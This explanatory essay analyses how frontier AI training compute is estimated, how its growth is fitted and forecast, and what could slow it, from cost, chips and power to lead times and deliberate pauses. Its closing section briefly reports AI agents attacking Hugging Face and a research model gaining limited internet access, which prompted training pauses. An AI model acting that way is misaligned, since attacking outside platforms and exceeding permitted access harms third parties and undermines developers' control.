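If researchers know what hardware a developer used and for how long, they can multiply:

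training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, reports that large runs typically reach 30–50% because chips lose time to memory bottlenecks and the network connecting them.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so it has to be estimated. According to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. For a 95-day run, the formula gives 1.9×10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.2×10^25 at 50%. Epoch AI's estimate is 2×10^25.

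The agreement is less reassuring because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on second-hand reports. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% intervals: a factor of 3 either way (0.5 OOM) for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 (1.5 OOM) for "Speculative". It gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. Taken literally, that interval puts GPT-4's training compute between 6×10^23 and 6×10^26 FLOP, and the upper end exceeds the estimate for Grok 4. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many chips were used or how long they ran. Uncertain utilisation contributes only about 0.2 OOM.

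When a developer has published the model's design, researchers can count the operations directly, and Epoch AI prefers this method:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training example. Processing the example takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each example, only those count. For the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. Its list of models gives 7.4×10^18, a difference of 0.03 OOM.

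If neither a model's hardware nor its design is known, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. This method gave an estimate of 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It overestimates compute for developers with unusually efficient algorithms, so Epoch AI tries to fit the curve to models of similar efficiency. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume such a relationship.

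Developers occasionally correct outside guesses about training compute. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick reproduced in Willison (2025). At Grok 4's cost per operation, $30 million would buy about 3×10^25 FLOP.

### The largest known run

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known in September 2026.

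Epoch AI inferred that estimate from what was known about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. One clue was xAI's statement, reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes.) The estimate implies a utilisation of about 57%, which is above the typical range. At 30–50%, the same chip-hours would give between 2.6×10^26 and 4.4×10^26 FLOP. That would lower the estimate by at most 0.3 OOM, or about five months of growth at the current pace.

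There may be larger undocumented runs. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls the claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026, so either the record has fallen behind the trend or larger runs haven't been made public.

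The second possibility is hard to dismiss because 19 of the 27 closed systems in Costa's audit lack a compute estimate. The 19 include every closed release from 2026 in his sample, whereas all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have an estimate. The sample is not a census, so this share may not hold for closed models in general. But the missing estimates are concentrated among recent closed models, where most people would look for the frontier, and Costa warns against treating the gaps as random. Only seven of his 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR measurement of task length, which leaves very little data for checking how additional compute affects task length.

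### What to count

Published figures also differ because they count different things. The number of models included in the frontier has little effect on the growth rate. In 2024, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty models and found that training compute had grown between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year since 2010. Changing the kind of definition had a larger effect. Epoch AI's earlier definition, which included models well above the average size for their period, gives only 3.7 times a year on the same data.

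It is also unclear how much of a model's training to include. Language models first learn to predict text in pre-training, then go through post-training, which increasingly consists of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database counts pre-training and records fine-tuning separately where the developer describes it as a distinct phase. This hardly mattered while pre-training took a hundred times as much compute as everything after it, but if the two phases take equal amounts, leaving one out lowers the total by 0.3 OOM. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to parity in eight months.

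Synthetic data raises a similar problem. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the small model's training compute could reasonably include the large model's, but there is no agreed rule. Epoch AI also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although 8-bit operations are easier for hardware to perform. Some of the recorded growth therefore comes from doing more operations at lower precision.

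These choices determine whether OpenAI's GPT-5 counts as an increase or a decrease in training compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

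Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques that appeared in September 2024 and produced reasoning models. These techniques let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. As an illustration, Epoch AI says a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would perform as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

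That explains why OpenAI could train a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that post-training needs many experiments and specially made data, that experiments and training are both slower on a large model, and that OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, which GPT-5 would have needed to continue the pattern, required at least 200,000. The company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

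GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also guesses that training GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million. The final run, which nearly all the trend data measure, would then have been less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

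The case also shows that training compute can grow at very different rates for the largest models and the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 0.2 OOM a year, while the largest runs were growing at 0.7 OOM a year. Some of the largest models were disappointing for their size. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some observers blame weaker algorithms. A forecaster who expects the milestone when the largest run reaches the required compute is therefore also assuming that its developer has algorithms about as good as anyone's.

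Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and indirect evidence supports this. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, and then fell a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Better algorithms or data could also have lowered the loss, and one researcher suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

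According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. Even so, several models near the top of the capability rankings may have used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Some of the models without estimates in Costa's audit may therefore have had smaller training runs than people suppose.

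### Fitting the line

The usual way to measure the pace is to plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fit a straight line:

log C(t) = b + g·t

C is training compute, t is time in years, b is the height of the line at t = 0, and the slope g is again the pace in OOM per year. The fit, called a linear regression, picks the b and g that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible in total. The slope works out as

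g = Σ(t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where y_i is the logarithm of model i's compute and the bars denote averages. Here are five well-known large runs, hand-picked for illustration, with Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Distance from the line (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | +0.08 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | +0.10 |
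| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10^25 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 0.00 |

With t counted from GPT-3's release, the fitted line is log C = 23.41 + 0.64·t, or growth of 4.4 times a year.

Because of the factor (t_i − t̄) in the formula, points at the ends of the period affect the slope more than points in the middle. If the estimate for GPT-4 were wrong by the full 1.5 OOM, the slope would change by only 0.01. If the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the estimated growth would be 3.6 or 5.3 times a year instead of 4.4. The missing estimates for 2026 matter so much because they fall at the end of the period, where a few points can change the slope.

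Random errors in the estimates tend to cancel across many models, but errors that drift over time bias the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI found signs, from only 22 models, that utilisation has been rising by about 10% a year. Researchers who assumed constant utilisation would understate growth in training compute by 0.04 OOM a year.

### Why published growth rates differ

| Source | Models and period | Growth per year (90% interval) | OOM per year |
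|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 models | 11.5× | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Notable models, 2010–2022 | 4.4× (3.8–5.3, a 95% interval) | 0.64 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 0.61 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, 2010–2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 0.72 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten since 2018, without two AlphaGo versions | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 0.62 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 0.98 |
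| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten language models since mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 0.70 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 0.70 |

A model is "notable" in Epoch AI's database if, for example, its paper has more than a thousand citations or it set a record on a well-known benchmark.

The slowdown in the headline growth figures, from a doubling every 3.4 months in 2018 to 5 times a year today, is partly real, because frontier models did grow faster in the 2010s. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that training compute for the top ten models grew 6.9 times a year, doubling every 4.3 months. The slight rise since the 2024 analysis, which summarized its fits as 4–5 times a year, probably doesn't reflect faster growth. That analysis had already found 5.0 for the largest language models, and the current figure describes nearly the same group with more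 data and a narrower interval.

The choice of models affects the growth estimate most when the chosen group is catching up with a larger one. Language models started out small and reached the frontier of the whole field around 2020, so a line through all notable language models since 2017 mixes the catch-up with the growth of the frontier. Extending that line assumes that the catch-up will continue, though it has already ended. Selecting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models gives growth of 10.9 times a year, but the interval is wide, from 4 to 63, because there were only five of them. GPT-5 then used less training compute than its predecessor.

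A short window makes the slope much less certain. With the same number of models per year, halving the window nearly triples the standard error, because there are fewer points and they are closer together in time. For notable models since February 2022, the 2024 analysis found growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. A longer window narrows the interval but may average over periods with different growth rates. Estimates vary less when the start dates being compared are close together. Epoch AI's separate study of growth since 2018 found a rate of 4.17 times a year, and starting in 2017 or 2019 instead changed it little.

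Outliers can also have a large effect on the growth estimate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit in the 2024 analysis as unrepresentative of modern machine learning. Including them lowers the top ten's growth after the 2018 slowdown from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because two very high points near the start of a period flatten the trend line. However, Epoch AI's list of models gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 6.5×10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system released a year earlier. At that size it would not be a high outlier, so the 2024 analysis must have used a much larger estimate.

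### Testing whether the line is straight

A regression can fit a straight line even to data that bend. In 2024 Epoch AI therefore compared plain exponential growth with three alternatives: a change of slope at some date, a jump with a change of slope, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until compute would become infinite on a finite date.

The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each additional parameter, so lower is better. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the models a thousand times and counted how often each alternative beat the plain exponential.

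| Growth model | Notable models: BIC (how often it beat the exponential) | Top ten without AlphaGo: BIC (how often it beat the exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 1,351.9 | 222.4 |
| Change of slope | 1,358.1 (42%) | 201.5 (100%) |
| Jump and change of slope | 1,361.3 (46%) | 203.2 (100%) |
| Hyperbolic | 1,354.5 (24%) | 261.6 (0%) |

For notable models, no other curve reliably fits the data better than a simple exponential, but that isn't strong evidence that the growth rate has been constant. Notable models include many small ones, whose training compute varies so much that it could obscure a fairly large change in the growth rate. When Epoch AI fitted a trend that allowed the rate to change, the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, and Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

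For the top ten models, the data are clear evidence of a break around 2018, with slower growth afterwards, and against hyperbolic growth. In 2023, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University found a similar slowdown using a different definition of the frontier. Epoch AI suggests that developers in the early 2010s had far more computing power available than they were using, so they could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which they had to build dedicated clusters. It is not confident in this explanation. It is also unsure what form the break took, because a jump fits slightly better than a simple change of slope when the AlphaGo programs are included.

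### How uncertain the extrapolation is

Epoch AI's current interval for growth in frontier training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOM. Starting from Grok 4, five years of growth at those rates would bring the frontier to between 5×10^29 and 4×10^30 FLOP, a spread of 0.9 OOM. The distribution for the compute requirement that Barnett centred on 10^32 FLOP has a 90% interval about ten OOM wide, so uncertainty about the growth rate is a minor part of a five-year forecast. That uncertainty grows in proportion to the time ahead, reaching 1.8 OOM after ten years.

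Individual runs also lie above or below the line. A preview version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits growth of 4.8 times a year and reports an R² of 0.91, meaning that the line accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. If the models were spread evenly over about five years, the typical distance from the line would be around 0.3 OOM. The standard formula for the variance of a new observation at time t combines this scatter, s, with the uncertainty about the line:

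s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Σ(t_i − t̄)²]

The 1 stands for the scatter of the new run, which is the same however far ahead the forecast goes. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and shrinks as the number of models, n, grows. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows with the distance extrapolated. For a single run five years ahead, scatter and slope uncertainty together give a 90% interval of about 0.7 OOM either way. Scatter makes early arrival slightly more likely, because only one run has to pass the requirement to reach the milestone, and the first that does will probably be above the line.

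The interval for the slope is probably too narrow. Researchers usually compute it by resampling the models at random many times, refitting the line each time and measuring how much the slope varies. This treats each model as independent evidence, but a company may train several models on the same cluster, and competitors react to each other's releases, so forty models contain less information than forty independent observations would.

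Every refit extends a straight line, so none of these calculations includes the chance that the trend stops because money, power or something else runs short. If growth continues at 5 times a year for two years and then drops to 2 times a year, the frontier will have moved 2.3 OOM after five years instead of 3.5. That shortfall of 1.2 OOM is larger than the whole 0.9 OOM spread from the uncertain slope, and 2.3 OOM is well below the lower end of that spread.

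The past record gives only a rough idea of how likely such a change is, because the top-ten data contain just one clear break in about 14 years. If breaks arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period would be 30%, though a break could also be an acceleration. Still, a forecaster who uses only the interval of 4 to 6 times a year assumes that chance is zero.

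## How long the growth can last

Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in mid-2025, and the cost of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a single run would cost $1 trillion in 2031 and as much as the world produces in a year by about 2035. Growth has to slow before then, because spending on one activity can't outgrow the economy forever. Forecasts more than a few years ahead therefore depend on assumptions about when growth will slow and how fast the frontier will move afterwards.

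### The parts of the pace

In OOM per year, the growth of training compute is roughly the growth of spending plus the growth of performance per dollar. Spending already includes run length, since a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. Adding run length as a third term would therefore count it twice unless it is first removed from spending. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold yearly growth in the value of the chips in use at any one time.

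| Component | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips in use | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Run length | 1.4× | 0.15 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Total | 5.2× | 0.72 |

The hardware term is an average of uneven growth. Epoch AI calculates it from the peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter and the prices buyers paid, and gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Because the average covers twelve quarters and includes one such jump, it is an unreliable guide to the next decade.

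Physical measurements give a slightly different breakdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown about 2.5 times a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6 times. If training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, the compute used per run would grow 3.5 times a year. The rest of the fivefold growth may come from higher utilisation, lower-precision arithmetic or runs that use a larger share of each machine.

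The components are likely to stop growing at different times. If run length stops growing and spending rises only with the economy, at about 3% a year, growth in compute would slow to 0.19 OOM a year, nearly all of it from better hardware. Compute would then double about every 19 months instead of every five months.

### Training runs and the supply of chips

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold (0.40 OOM) a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

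Training compute can grow faster than this for a while because the largest run uses only a small part of the world's chips:

run = world's chips × company's share × share given to the run × run length

The formula leaves out utilisation. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the world's stock of chips will eventually grow at that rate too. For runs to grow fivefold a year, the other three factors together must double every year. Two of them can't exceed 100%, and the third has a practical limit of around nine months.

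By a rough calculation, the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year until autumn 2028. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equal to 28,000 H100s working for a full year, and on the fivefold trend the largest run would have needed about 60,000 by the end of 2025. The world then had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, about 1.7 million of which served OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a company of OpenAI's size gave a third of its chips to one run for nine months, that run would be seven times the trend value. (Epoch AI estimates that all training takes roughly a third of AI power, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.) If the company's stock of chips grows 2.5 times a year, the margin halves every year and runs out in just under three years.

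Concentrating the world's chips in one company extends the growth by about three more years. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* guesses that the best-resourced company might hold a third of AI data-centre power and put 80% of it into a single training run. With those shares of the world's chips, a company could do a run about 50 times the trend value, and its largest possible run would stay above the trend until 2031.

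The leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept up that difference in growth rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even with better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would be $16 trillion in 2031.

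Financing is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

Over five years, frontier training compute rises by 3.5 OOM if it grows fivefold a year and by 2.0 OOM if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The difference of 1.5 OOM, a factor of 32, is larger than the 0.9 OOM spread that comes from uncertainty about the fitted slope. A milestone 3.5 OOM away would take five years to reach at the faster rate and almost nine at the slower one.

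### A random date for the bend

A forecaster who expects a slowdown but can't say when it will come can treat the date as a random variable. Epoch AI did this in a 2022 projection that runs to 2080. It assumed that growth would at some point slow from the deep-learning era's doubling every six months (0.60 OOM a year) to the older trend of a doubling roughly every 20 months (0.18 OOM a year). The older trend roughly matches Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. It is also close to the 0.19 OOM a year given above for growth once spending stops outgrowing the economy.

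Epoch AI took the possible dates from three scenarios, updating an analysis that Ryan Carey had published in 2018.

| Scenario | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Years added by specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Almost none | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

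The three durations imply almost the same limit on spending. In the bearish scenario, compute grows 0.60 OOM a year and cheaper hardware supplies 0.08 of that, so spending has to grow 0.52 OOM a year, or just over 4 OOM in eight years. Spending also grows just over 4 OOM in the middle scenario, over the nine years before specialised chips extend the trend, and in the bullish scenario, over twelve years. In each case fast growth ends when spending has risen about 14,000-fold from its 2022 level, and the scenarios differ mainly in how much compute the hardware provides for that money.

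Hardware performance per dollar has since grown faster than Epoch AI's weights suggested. At 49% a year, it rises tenfold in 5.8 years, which is between the middle and bullish scenarios that together had a weight of only 25%. However, the 49% figure covers just three years and measures the performance of AI chips, so it already includes some of the specialisation that the scenarios count separately.

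To simulate one path, Epoch AI drew a reversion date from the mixture of scenarios. It also resampled its historical models at random and refitted both growth rates, so that each path had its own fast and slow pace. (For the slow pace it averaged the fitted rate with the standard 20-month doubling, because the early data alone were too noisy.) It repeated this 10,000 times. Within a path, the pace slides from fast to slow:

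pace(t) = fast^w(t) × slow^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−t² ÷ 2τ²)

Here t is the time in years since 2022, and τ is the time in years from 2022 to the reversion date. The weight w starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Epoch AI states that w equals one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives exp(−½), or 0.61. Under that formula, w reaches one half at t = 1.18τ, which is 9.4 years after 2022 if τ is eight years.

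This makes little difference to the projection. With τ = 8, the pace at the reversion date is 0.37 OOM a year under the printed formula and 0.33 if w is one half. The shape of the curve matters more, because the pace starts to fall long before the reversion date. It is down to 0.52 OOM a year after four years and is still 0.21 after sixteen. In this model the slowdown is too gradual for an observer to identify a point where the trend ends.

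Growth also has to be added up year by year, which gives 4.1 OOM over the first eight years, compared with 4.8 if there were no bend. The printed formula for a path instead multiplies the latest pace by all the years since 2022, which would give only 3.0 OOM. Epoch AI's published medians rise by 2.8 OOM between 2025 and 2030 alone, so its simulation probably added up the growth year by year.

The median path reaches 10^28.7 FLOP in 2030, with an interval from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5. The interval extends 2 orders of magnitude below the median but only 0.8 above it, because an early reversion can remove much of the growth, while a late one only lets the existing trend continue. By 2050 the interval is 7 orders of magnitude wide. A regression on past data alone would have given a much narrower and more symmetrical range.

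Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions, partly because Moore's law may break down, in which case even the slower trend would be too fast. The projection assumes that the field can fall back to the slower pace and sustain it indefinitely, which becomes less plausible the further ahead the projection runs.

### A ceiling

The Direct Approach bends the trend with a ceiling instead of a date:

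f(v) = l × (1 − exp(−v ÷ l))

Here v is the value that the trend alone would give, and l is the ceiling. While v is far below l, the function f nearly equals v. The function is at 63% of l when v equals l and at 86% when v is twice l, but it never quite reaches l.

This example assumes that a single training run can cost at most $1 trillion. If spending starts at the cost of Grok 4 and grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, the trend reaches $257 billion in mid-2030, and the function lowers that to $227 billion. The trend reaches $1 trillion about a year later, when the function gives $632 billion. Within another two years, spending has practically stopped growing, and frontier training compute increases only through better hardware.

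The most anyone would pay for a training run has little effect on when growth slows. Lowering that ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 billion brings the slowdown forward by only 1.8 years, because spending takes that long to grow tenfold. The ceiling matters much more for how far the frontier has moved a decade later.

Applying the same function to the logarithm of compute produces a very different forecast. Suppose the ceiling is 6 OOM above the present frontier. Five years of trend growth would add 3.5 OOM, but the function reduces this to 2.65. Growth slows from the beginning, even though compute is still more than a thousandfold below the ceiling after those five years. Anyone using a formula of this kind therefore needs to state whether v measures compute or its logarithm.

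### Lead times

A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI proposes a reason why growth would slow, which a random end date or a ceiling does not provide. Investors are uncertain about returns, and scaling a company's compute a thousandfold at once could waste an enormous amount of money. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn and then decide on the next one. Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because larger purchases require more construction.

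| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

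Epoch AI summarises the table as roughly one more year of lead time for every tenfold increase. It applies this to OpenAI, which it estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. The trend alone would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI projects that the cluster would arrive around 2035.

That five-year delay depends heavily on how the delays combine. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 OOM, so adding one year per OOM would postpone the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it accumulates lead times from one expansion to the next. It also says the effect could be half as large, though in that passage it has lead time increasing by eight months per OOM rather than a year.

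The evidence since then has mostly gone against a strong version of the argument. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion, a Meta data centre in Louisiana, in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 it expected the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and estimated that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Spending hasn't visibly slowed either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. None of this tests the upper rows of investment, where companies would have to wait for new chip factories.

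Satellite images and permits reveal large data centres years before they open, which makes the near future easier to predict. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), until the second half of 2027.

Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform about 1.4×10^28 FLOP in nine months. A run that started in December 2026 would end in September 2027, when the fivefold trend from Grok 4 reaches about 1.6×10^28 FLOP. This could just about keep the record on trend, but only if that run used the whole site, and SpaceXAI shares it with other companies. A developer could also link several sites, though Epoch AI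 says this has been uncommon so far.

### How long a run can usefully take

A training run can't go on getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and older algorithms. Suppose the run must finish on a fixed date. Starting it L years before that date provides L years of computation, but the quality of the hardware and software is lower by a factor of exp(−rL), where r is their combined rate of improvement. The useful output is proportional to

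L × exp(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware performance per dollar. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median, whose interval runs from 6 to 14 months. Faster progress shortens the best run: if algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be under six months.

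If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changes, growth then slows from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times a year, a difference of 0.15 OOM a year, or 0.7 OOM over five years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, which would mean a larger slowdown, but the growth rates in the table above imply a share closer to a fifth.

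Developers could compensate by adding chips faster. They can also ease the limit by adding new chips to a run already under way, which is partly why Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main scenario. Swapping in a better algorithm partway through a run is harder, so some limit remains.

### The case for growth to 2030

Physical limits will probably allow several more years of growth. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of the main bottlenecks would allow by 2030.

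| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power spread across several US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Each step of training has an unavoidable delay, called latency. Larger models need more sequential steps, so beyond some size a run can't finish in time no matter how many chips it uses. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing.

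Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on a cluster drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the increase in power from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold, which gives roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States can generate about 1,200 gigawatts, so the difficulty is getting that much power to one company's data centres in a few years. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI later calculated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts if trends continued, and it considered the power the hardest of the three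 to obtain.

These results support a slower trend to 2030 than fivefold growth a year, although people sometimes cite them as support for extending the fivefold trend. Training compute would only need to about triple each year to get from Grok 4 to 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Fivefold growth each year would lead to about 3×10^30 FLOP, which is fifteen times larger and above the top of the range for power.

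In a simulation, each bottleneck gets its own distribution, and the frontier on each simulated path is the lowest of the limits drawn. The combined outlook is therefore worse than the outlook for any single bottleneck. If power had a 70% chance of allowing a given run and chips independently had an 80% chance, the run would be possible only 56% of the time. In practice, the limits aren't fully independent, because a developer with enough money can overcome several of them.

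Even if continued growth is feasible, no one may be willing to pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth will probably continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might depart from the trend. It also names shortages of chips or energy, and says growth could accelerate if AI automates much of its own research.

### Deliberate pauses

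Developers can also slow down by choice. In the simplest model, a pause is an interval of length d in which the pace drops from g to some lower value g_p, and the frontier ends up

(g − g_p) × d

behind where it would have been. At 0.70 OOM a year, a complete stop of one year costs 0.70 OOM and a stop of six weeks costs 0.08, a factor of 1.2.

OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It paused this work because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a forthcoming model had shown signs of dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained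 limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

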